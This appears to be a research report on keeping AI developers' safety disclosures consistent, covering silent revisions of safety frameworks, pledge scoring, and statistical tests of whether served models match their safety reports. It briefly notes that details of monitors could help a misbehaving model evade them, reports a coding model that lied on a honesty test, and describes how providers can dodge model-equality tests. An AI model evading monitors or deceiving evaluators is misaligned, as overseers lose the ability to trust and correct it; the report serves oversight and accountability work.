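# Keeping AI developers' safety disclosures consistent across regulators, customers and the public

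## What consistent disclosure means and who receives what

Companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describe the safety of those models in published policies and test reports, separate filings with regulators, answers to business customers and warnings to investors about what could go wrong. The readers of one document rarely see all the others. Disclosure is consistent when these accounts agree wherever they cover the same point, and when a developer that withholds something from a reader tells that reader so. A developer can be consistent and still tell everyone the same false thing, but consistency is easier to check from outside than truth, and if two accounts contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

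### The documents and their readers

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on dangerous capabilities. It sets thresholds, commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one, and states the consequence if it has. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A developer can have more than one. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices line up with Californian and European rules, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

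A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its test results and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many people use "model card" for the same thing. Strictly, though, a model card covers only the trained model, while a system card covers the whole product, including filters and usage rules. Publishing only a model card can therefore leave the rest of the product undocumented. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, observed that Google had published a model card for its language model PaLM 2 but nothing comparable for Bard, the chat service that ran on it.

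Some developers also write risk reports, which give their current assessment of the danger from their models. Anthropic's policy has sections on what the company may redact from these reports and on outside review. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, the power to request such a review and to approve the reviewers.

Regulators receive documents that the public does not. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and it exempts those summaries from the state's public-records law. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act, developers give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, essentially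 without redactions. They publish a summary "with removals" only where publication is necessary.

Business customers receive different information. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* provides a single form that marks whether each item is meant for companies building products on the model, the AI Office or national authorities, so the developer can prepare a separate extract for each from one form. Recipients must keep the information confidential. Customers also collect assurances that no code of practice describes, such as contract clauses and replies to security questionnaires. Investors read offering documents that list risks. Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States file these documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and anyone can search them in its EDGAR database. NTIA cited EDGAR as a precedent for giving the public access to AI disclosures.

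| Document | Who receives it | Who can compare it with another account |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everyone, sometimes in shortened form | Anyone who kept an earlier copy; a regulator with the full text |
| System card | Everyone | A regulator with a fuller report; testers with access to the model |
| Risk report | The public, with redactions; sometimes outside reviewers, with fewer | Those reviewers |
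| Confidential filing | One regulator | That regulator, against the published documents |
| Customer assurance | One customer | That customer, against the published documents; two customers, if their contracts let them talk |
| Investor document | Investors, or everyone once the company is listed | Investors; after listing, anyone |

Only the developer holds the full set of its disclosures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports form a written record that regulators and others can hold against them later. This argument is sound for records that an outsider can compare, but it is much weaker for filings in Sacramento and Brussels, because each office keeps its filing under its own confidentiality rules.

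### Why one text does not suit every reader

Almost nobody proposes disclosing everything to everyone, and for good reasons, although that would be the simplest rule. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to be publicly transparent about their safety work, except where this would increase risk or expose commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They were to share more detailed material with trusted actors such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) examines how that information might be divided.

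One reason to withhold details from the public is that some are dangerous. Testing whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon produces transcripts, and a developer should not publish the successful ones. Another reason is security. In Belfield's example, a company states publicly that its data-centre protection meets its own promises, and tells the government which of five graded security levels it has reached and how. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between describing how a developer trains a model to behave well, which will generally reveal no weakness, and describing the monitors that catch bad behaviour, which can help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, evade them.

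The remaining reason is to protect trade secrets. For instance, the share of computing power that a company devotes to internal research could reveal its strategy to competitors. OpenAI's policy allows for both concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its clause that disclosures "may be redacted or summarized where necessary", which gives intellectual property and safety as examples.

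Developers may also want to redact information because it is embarrassing, a reason that California's list of permitted redactions does not include. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that their safeguards failed. Outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction hides a weapons recipe or a bad result. Yet confidentiality has some value even for bad results, since a company that expects publication may examine itself less thoroughly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers reviews by outsiders working inside a developer, describes four options for disclosure: no public mention of the review, a bare statement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. For reports, it suggests that the developer could correct factual errors and request redactions while the evaluator keeps editorial control.

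### An invented report

Suppose a developer writes a safety report of eight paragraphs. In the fifth, it reports that testers made 400 attempts to break through the model's safeguards and that 12 of them, or 3%, succeeded. The sixth and seventh are confidential because they explain how the attacks worked. A regulator receives all eight paragraphs. A hospital that wants to buy access to the model receives the six that aren't confidential, with a note explaining why two are missing.

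So far nothing is wrong. But the developer could mislead the hospital in at least three ways.

It could alter the text. The hospital's copy says that 2 of 400 attempts succeeded, and the regulator's copy still says 12.

It could leave out something that matters. Suppose the sixth paragraph records that all 12 successes came from one technique, which the testers tried only 40 times, so it worked 30% of the time. The hospital reads a correct figure of 3% but doesn't learn that an attacker who knows the right method is far more likely to succeed. A cruder developer would also delete the fifth paragraph and renumber the rest so the hospital saw no gap.

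A developer could also give a hospital an accurate, unaltered test report but supply a different system from the one tested. For example, the testers may have attacked a model with an output filter, while the hospital's account runs without it because the filter was slow.

### Equivocation and its neighbours

The altered figure is what computer scientists call *equivocation*. *Validating Labelled State Transition and Message Production Systems* (2022), a theoretical work on networks with faulty members, gives the standard illustration. A group of computers must agree on the value of a single bit, and one of them reports 0 to some of the others and 1 to the rest. Each message looks fine by itself, so the fault can be detected only by someone who sees both.

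For safety disclosures, equivocation means giving different audiences conflicting versions of what the developer presents as one statement or record. *Non-equivocation* means that a developer cannot do this without someone being able to detect and prove it. *ClaimChain* (2017), a design for distributing encryption keys to users of messaging services, uses labels to make precise what counts as one record. Within one block of records, an owner cannot show two readers different claims under the same label. Across successive blocks, the design only makes equivocation detectable, because an owner who refers inconsistently to earlier records cannot also produce a valid proof of consistency. In the invented case, the label is the report's title and version number, which appear on both copies.

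Some neighbouring situations look similar and call for different remedies.

A developer may change a text without notice. Zhu found nine files that developers had reworded and reposted at the same web address or under the same version label, without a new identifier. People who downloaded the framework before and after such a replacement hold different documents with the same name, so the effect is about the same as equivocation. The problem is the missing notice, not the revision, since frameworks ought to change as models do. Even a notice may be hard to check. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main policy, lists the changes across four versions, but Zhu reports that the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal that hosts the document, so readers cannot verify the list.

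Lawful redactions and summaries also give different readers different texts. The hospital's six-paragraph copy is not equivocation, because it contradicts nothing in the full report and discloses the omission. Summaries are harder to judge than redactions. "About 3% of attacks succeeded" is a fair summary of the fifth paragraph, "attacks rarely succeeded" is arguable, and "no attack succeeded" conflicts with the regulator's copy, however short the document is.

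Readers can also draw different conclusions from the same true statement. A hospital's purchasing manager reads that 3% of attack attempts succeed and concludes that the safeguards work. The hospital's security engineer reads the same sentence, assumes an attacker will make 100 independent attempts at the same odds, and calculates the chance of at least one success as 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Comparing documents won't reveal a fault here, but a better explanation of the number would help.

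### Five questions about a disclosure

"Is this disclosure reliable?" is therefore too broad a question. It combines five separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

1. *Is the document unchanged?* The developer might prepare two conflicting files on Monday and never touch either again. On Friday the hospital and the regulator can each confirm that their own copy is as it was.
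2. *Did everyone get the same one?* Everyone might receive the same shortened report, renumbered to hide the missing paragraph.
3. *Is anything material missing?* All eight paragraphs might reach every reader and describe a model that the developer has since replaced.
4. *Does it describe the system in use?* The report might concern exactly the model and filter that the hospital uses, while the testers miscounted, and 48 attacks succeeded.
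5. *Is it true?* Nothing in the first four answers settles this.

The fourth question is harder to answer than it looks because a product name can refer to more than one thing. According to the European code's glossary, one model may exist in many versions, fine-tuned for different purposes or fitted with different tools and safeguards. On the fifth question, Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders without access to internal models may be unable to confirm much beyond what the developer chooses to disclose.

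A good document also doesn't have to satisfy the questions in order. If a developer discovers the miscount and corrects it, the document becomes more accurate even though it has changed.

### Hashes, commitments and pledges

The basic tool for the first question is a *hash*, a fixed-length fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, for example, is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a value usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same value, but changing even "12" to "2" gives one that looks entirely different. Some files must share a fingerprint, since there are more possible files than fingerprints, but finding two that do would take an infeasible amount of computation. Zhu stored a SHA-256 hash of every framework version so that anyone can later check that a file is the one the study used.

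A hash helps with the second question too. The regulator and a second regulator with the same full report could read their 64 characters to each other over the telephone without disclosing any of the text. A mismatch would show that their files differ, but not how. Saving the report in another format changes the hash, and so does an honest redaction, so the hash of the hospital's six paragraphs will never match the hash of the regulator's eight.

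Cryptographers use hashes to make *commitments*, a word that has a different meaning in AI policy. A cryptographic commitment is a short published value that fixes a document without revealing it, so anyone who later receives the document can check it against the value. *A Protocol for Compliant, Obliviously Managed Electronic Transfers* (2025) describes a digital payment design in which record-keepers "commit" short values that stand for their records to a shared ledger, to guard against producing two versions. In AI policy, a commitment is a promise. Zhu includes any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may", and the Seoul companies called their promises the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

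*Pledge* is the better word for a promise about conduct because it distinguishes the promise from a cryptographic commitment. A developer that promises to test every model before release has made a pledge, which it can break without changing the document that contains it. Publishing a cryptographic commitment to a test report doesn't bind the developer to any conduct, but it prevents the developer from later passing off a different text as the report it committed to.

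## Studies of how published safety frameworks change

A developer can drop a pledge by publishing a new version of its framework that omits it. Anyone who wants to hold the developer to the pledge then needs to know what changed, but few people compare two long policy documents line by line. Most will read the developer's own account of the revision, which may be a changelog at the back of the document or a blog post. In September 2026, Zhu measured how much those accounts leave out.

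### How the study counted changes

Zhu collected 43 files from the twelve developers with a published framework, counting every labelled version and every replacement posted under an old label. Zhu could use nine companion documents to check whether a pledge that disappeared from a framework had moved elsewhere. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions, which made nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced each pledge in twelve of these pairs, 710 in total.

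For each pledge in the earlier version, the study looks for a counterpart in the later one and records whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Pledges that appear only in the later version count as additions. A change is *material* if it alters the pledge's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose or what follows from a result. Rewording a pledge at the same strength is not material, but changing "will" to "may" is, and so is dropping an item from a list that begins with "including".

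The next step is to read only the developer's account and ask whether a reader would learn of each change. There are three possible answers:

- *Announced.* The reader would learn that this pledge changed, and in which direction. Meta's changelog stated that the consequence of reaching its "high" risk threshold had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- *Partly announced.* The developer mentions the pledge, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". It had gone from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve.
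- *Silent.* The developer published an account but did not mention the change. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access to its models. In the next version only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remained, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned it.

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. A partial announcement could count either way, so Zhu calculates the rate twice. If a revision contains M material changes, of which P are partly announced and S are silent, then:

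strict rate = (P + S) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Google DeepMind, for example, made 27 material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its framework. It announced 14, partly announced 10 and left 3 out. The strict rate, which includes the partly announced changes, is 13/27, or 48%. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 3/27, or 11%. The table gives Zhu's counts for all eight traced revisions that came with an account.

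| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
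| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

### How much went unannounced, and in which direction

Across eight of the twelve traced revisions, developers failed to identify 64% of their material changes on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. These totals exclude the other four revisions, all by xAI, because xAI published no account of any of them. Those four contain 88 material changes. Counting these as unidentified would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

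The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. A developer that loosens three related pledges and announces this in one vague sentence is marked down three times, whereas a coarser count would mark it down once. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation by section, counting a whole section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. Even under this generous rule, the strict rate is 49% and the lenient rate is 20%.

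Of the 306 material changes to existing pledges that the study traced, 230 (75%) weakened the pledge, removed it or moved it out of the framework. This share excludes 173 new pledges, and counting each of those as a strengthening would lower it to 48%. The 230 also include changes that strengthened a pledge in some ways and weakened it in others, but leaving these out only lowers the 75% to 70%.

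A weaker pledge is not always a worse one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them would have forced a costly slowdown. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as evidence that voluntary rules fail under competition. His remark also suggests that a softer rule might produce more honest test results. The study counts what a pledge requires and does not show which effect is larger.

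The finding most relevant to honest disclosure is that, on the strict reading, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) but only 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The odds of going unidentified were about twice as high for a weakening as for a strengthening (odds ratio 2.12, p = 0.022). Google DeepMind fully announced none of the 23 weakenings in its two traced revisions.

On the lenient reading this asymmetry disappears. Developers left out 33% of weakenings altogether and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance (odds ratio 1.15, p = 0.74). The asymmetry therefore comes from partial announcements, which cover 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Developers that weaken a pledge are more likely than those that strengthen one to mention the subject without saying how the pledge changed. For example, DeepMind reported that it had "sharpened"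 its capability levels, but one level that had referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" now compares it only with "historical rates".

The statistical evidence for the asymmetry is also weaker than it looks from the p-value. The test treats all 241 changes as independent, but changes in the same revision are described in a single account, probably written by the same few people. The difference is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which supports the finding. But four of the eight contain four or fewer strengthenings, so some of those comparisons are based on very little data.

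Zhu considers two explanations for this asymmetry, both from the sociology of organisations. The first draws on Diane Vaughan's work on the *Challenger* launch decision. In a specialised organisation nobody sees the whole, so changelog writers record the changes they intended and miss the rest. This would explain why changelogs have gaps, but not why the gaps fall more often on weakenings. The second is that organisations talk more about the formal rules they add than about those they relax. Zhu thinks the asymmetry fits the second explanation better, but draws no conclusion about motive, since changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about what is new. The asymmetry vanishes on the lenient reading, so it supports a claim about how developers word their announcements, not about what they choose to omit.

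### Changelogs and redlines

Itemised changelogs were not clearly more informative than narrative accounts such as blog posts. The share of changes left unidentified or only partly identified (the strict rate) was 61% for revisions with an itemised list and 70% for those with a narrative, but with only eight revisions this difference could be chance (p = 0.13). Length did not help much either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was the longest in the study, at more than 14,000 words, but left 58 of 86 changes unidentified or only partly identified, including the move of its security-audit pledges into a separate compliance framework.

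Zhu argues that the number of separate items a developer lists is what matters. Developers that listed more items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified (the rank correlation between the number of items and the strict rate was −0.58). This is weak evidence, because the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes to be explained.

A *redline* is a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked. Of the twelve developers, only Anthropic publishes redlines. It has done so for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. To see what a redline adds, Zhu traced the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which made five material changes to 61 pledges. The redline marked all five, while Anthropic's two prose accounts of the revision left one out and mentioned another without giving the direction of the change.

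But a redline does not show which edits matter. This one contained fifteen edits, six of them editorial, such as a new date and version number. It also does not show the direction of each change, and Anthropic never stated a direction for two of the five changes. A redline of a very large revision might mark most of the page.

A revision published with a redline (a marked comparison with the old version) gets a silent revision rate of zero by definition, because anyone who looks can see every change. This slightly overstates the advantage of redlines, since anyone who has both versions can make one with ordinary software and see every change in revisions published without one. A published redline saves readers this work, but they still need the old version to check that the developer compared the new text with the right document.

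Zhu proposes a list of every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Neither California nor the European code of practice currently requires such a list. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. There are too few revisions to show whether the law had an effect, but there is no sign of improvement.

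### Files replaced under an unchanged label

In all of these revisions, the developer gave the new text a new name. Developers also replaced nine files without changing the name, and in most of these the changes were harmless. OpenAI altered some punctuation, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired broken text.

Only Meta's file contained changes that Zhu judged material. Meta published version 1.1 of its framework on 3 February 2025, but by 28 March the file labelled version 1.1 had different text. Meta had deleted "most advanced" and "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so the framework no longer covered a model that only matched the best existing systems. Meta had also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" in the condition for withholding a model.

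This is the closest thing to equivocation in the study. Two people could each cite Meta's version 1.1 accurately and still disagree about whether it covers a given model. The case differs from the altered hospital report because Meta appears to have shown everyone the same file on any given day, and there is no evidence in the record that it chose who would see which file.

Both of the study's copies of version 1.1 come from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages. If a reader had only a copy saved on a laptop, its hash would prove that the copy differed from Meta's current file, but not that Meta had ever published it. An independent archive can supply that evidence if it happened to save the page at the right time.

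Some replacements that the study sets aside as immaterial might still interest readers. Two days after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI removed "AISI", an abbreviation for government AI safety institutes, from a list of organisations it had worked with to identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. The sentence isn't a promise about future conduct, so a study of pledges has little reason to count the change. But someone checking whether a government body had helped design the filter would reach a different conclusion depending on which version they read.

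### How reliable the coding is

Zhu wrote the codebook, formed the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the documents independently. A system built on Claude coded the documents first, and other runs of Claude checked its work. Agreement between them may only show that similar models make similar mistakes. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because Anthropic makes Claude and its own policy accounts for 42% of the changes in the table.

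The checks show that the 75% figure for weakenings is more reliable than the two silent revision rates. Two further Claude models coded a sample of fifty pledges, and Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and 0.92 on what had happened to the pledge. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change, below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

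The lenient rate, which counts only changes that go unmentioned, fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mainly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The strict rate, which counts all changes that are not clearly announced, fell only from 67% to 64%. It is therefore safer to say that about two thirds of changes are not clearly announced than to give a precise figure for how many go unmentioned.

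Some of the coding requires fine judgement despite the written rules. The codebook treats a change to an example introduced by "e.g." as immaterial, yet counts DeepMind's removal of "(e.g. 2x)" as a weakening. This is defensible because DeepMind also dropped the baseline years, but another reader might have decided differently.

Nobody has applied the same measure to other documents, such as bank policies or aircraft manuals, so it is unclear whether rates such as 64% are unusual. The study also excludes system cards, so it doesn't show whether developers quietly alter their test results.

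### Monitoring edits as they happen

*Privacy Policies over Time* (2021), by Amos and colleagues, used more than a million privacy policies from the Internet Archive to track how such policies changed. Zhu treats this study as the closest precedent and adds the company's own account of each change, which is needed to identify silent edits. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026), a preliminary investigation of internet platforms, tracks policy updates alongside the notices users receive about them. It examines whether platforms notify users in good time, not whether the notices are complete.

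The Midas Project, a non-profit group, runs a monitor called Watchtower that logs edits to AI developers' policy documents, including unannounced ones. It also records cases in which the group believes that a company broke its own policy, which comparing versions of a document cannot detect. For example, xAI's framework of August 2025 said that the company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher's article on Watchtower's findings, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model for coding. The pledge was still in the framework, unchanged. According to Zhu, xAI replaced the number with a general criterion in June 2026 without announcing it.

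Watchtower can detect a change soon after it happens, while a reader may still be able to save the old page. But it lists cases without measuring how often they occur, and the Midas Project, which runs it, campaigns for stricter rules, so the list cannot show how typical the cases are.

### Scoring what developers publish about their pledges

A developer can also leave a pledge unchanged for years without ever saying whether it is keeping the pledge. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight pledges that companies first made to the US government in 2023. They split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched 16 companies' public documents for evidence that they met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies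 did worst on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A score of zero means that the search found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the pledges required companies to publish anything, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. The scores are best read as a measure of how much an outsider could confirm up to the end of 2024, when Wang and colleagues stopped collecting documents.

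The White House pledges also came in two versions. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made promises about models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. When eight more joined that September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best. Calling all fifteen companies' pledges "the White House commitments" obscures this difference.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that July that, according to the index, the leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas for the index, using evidence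 collected up to 3 June 2026, and no company got more than a C+.

The grades are expert opinions, and each reviewer could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The Future of Life Institute says it could not verify individual company claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panel members share its concerns.

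Zhu's line-by-line comparison supports much of the finding about pause pledges, but "quietly" is misleading for several of the best-known changes. Anthropic explained at length in February 2026 why it was giving up its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. OpenAI listed in its changelog that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, and Meta listed its move away from "Do not release". The word better fits an earlier change at Anthropic. In October 2024, the company replaced a pledge to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and did not mention the change in its account of that revision.

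## Tests of whether a safety report describes the model being served

A safety report can go out of date because the system it describes can change while the product keeps its name. The answer a customer gets depends on the model's weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation), filters that block certain requests or answers, and software that routes each request to one of several models. The company may also *quantise* a model, storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its behaviour.

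*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour and that the provider does not disclose. Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2025 bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Three times in 2025, xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt, which the company blamed on rogue employees or a bad update.

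### What developers publish about the model they tested

Abraham and Bucknall looked for a *chain of custody*, a way for an outsider to trace the model that answers a request to the safety report on that exact model. Using public documents and ordinary customer access, one rater scored nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions. The same rater scored seven hosts, companies that serve other developers' models, on four questions. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the companies independently.

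Several of the questions distinguish *snapshots*, which are fixed versions of a model, from general names such as "GPT-5".

| What an outsider can find | Developers (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each general name points to | 2 |
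| A safety report that names the tested snapshot | 1 |
| A way to match the served model to its report | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Most of these developers test their models and publish the results without saying precisely which model they tested. Their changelogs are little help. Eight of the nine keep one, but mostly to record launches and prices. Only three use it to describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, according to the paper's scores, though the number given in its text is four.

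OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5, for example, reports safety scores for models that it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. A customer who wants a fixed version requests gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not connect this snapshot to either name, so the customer cannot tell whether the published scores came from that snapshot.

DeepSeek's customers could continuously request a model by the name deepseek-chat from May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. DeepSeek announced these releases, but a hospital that tested deepseek-chat in the first month and never changed its software would have ended up using a model it had never tested.

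Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot it tested. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it states that it ran its evaluations on the final released version. However, some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but those scores do not describe the product on sale.

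The zero for matching a served model to its report depends on a strict reading of the question. A customer of Opus 4.7 can read the model's name in the reply and look up the card with that name, which arguably counts as a match. Abraham and Bucknall give no credit for this because the provider supplies the name, and no outsider can check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it are the ones Anthropic tested. A more generous rater would have given Anthropic the point, making the total one in nine.

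Matching a safety report to the model being served is harder when another company hosts the model. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default and OpenAI's own service does not, so a customer who moves from one to the other gets different safeguards on the same model. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, states the numerical precision at which it serves each model. Developers' own chatbots are also hard to match to a report, because none of the seven developers that run both a chatbot and a service for programmers discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

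Replicate, another host, has a better system. It identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can record the hash and return months later to the same version. Developers could print such an identifier in a system card today. The hash identifies the files, but a customer still has to trust Replicate to run them. Checking that without trusting Replicate would require either hardware attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software and data it ran, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the weights.

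### How to compare two models from outside

Without a chain of custody, an outsider can still question the served model and compare its answers statistically with those of a trusted copy. A word-for-word comparison doesn't work because models normally choose their words partly at random, and differences in hardware and software are enough to alter the text even with this randomness switched off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) switched it off and never got an exact match between hosted models and their own copies in 100 queries.

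The method that later work builds on comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. It has three steps.

1. *Collect answers.* The auditor sends the same 25 prompts to the trusted copy and to the served model, ten times each on average, which gives 250 answers from each.
2. *Measure the distance between the two sets.* The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). If S(R,R) is the average similarity among the reference answers, S(A,A) the average among the served model's answers, and S(R,A) the average between the two sets, then

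   distance = S(R,R) + S(A,A) − 2 × S(R,A)

Two identical models should give three roughly equal averages and a distance near zero.
3. *Find out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.* The auditor randomly splits all 500 answers into two groups of 250, measures the distance between the groups, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

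If only 3 shuffles in 1,000 reach the observed distance, the p-value is 0.003 and the models almost certainly differ. An auditor who flags every p-value below 0.05 will wrongly accuse about one in twenty honest providers.

With that threshold, Gao and colleagues detected quantised and watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.) The test caught swaps between unrelated models every time, but swaps between some close relatives in Meta's Llama family only about three times in four. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial *endpoints*, each one model served by one company. All offered Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could run their own reference copy. Using a stricter threshold of 0.01, which should produce less than one false alarm by chance among 31 endpoints, they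 found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Testing the most expensive endpoint cost 14 to 93 cents per set of prompts.

This is strong evidence that the 11 endpoints behaved differently from Meta's model, but it does not show why. A host might have quantised the weights or handled a setting incorrectly. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company. Azure and another host, Deepinfra, also passed every test.

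Cai and colleagues found the method less effective against providers who cheat. On smaller models it usually detected quantisation in fewer than 20% of trials. It worked better on larger ones, but a provider could defeat it by sending only a fifth of requests to the quantised model, which cut detection to roughly the rate of false alarms. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style could not tell quantised models from the originals either, with accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. Benchmark scores also differed little, with one Llama model scoring 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its quantised version 77.8%.

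### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

A test that costs a dollar becomes expensive when it is run every hour on hundreds of endpoints. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheaper method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The auditor sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records these values. Almost any change to the model's weights shifts them slightly, but they also vary a little between requests, so the auditor averages them and uses shuffling, as above, to decide whether two averages differ by more than chance.

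However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned the values. The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text. It works at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the token it scores highest. If one token scores well above the rest, a small change to the weights doesn't alter the answer, so the auditor can't detect it. But for some prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues call *border inputs*, two tokens tie for the highest score, and repeated requests return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time.

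Their mathematics shows how sharp this contrast is. Suppose that a change to the weights raises the scores of the two tied tokens at rates a and b, and let τ be the temperature. Their general formula for the squared signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how well any test can do, then reduces to

SNR² = (a − b)² / 4τ²

As τ approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit unless the two scores change by exactly the same amount. If there is a single leading token, the ratio falls to zero instead.

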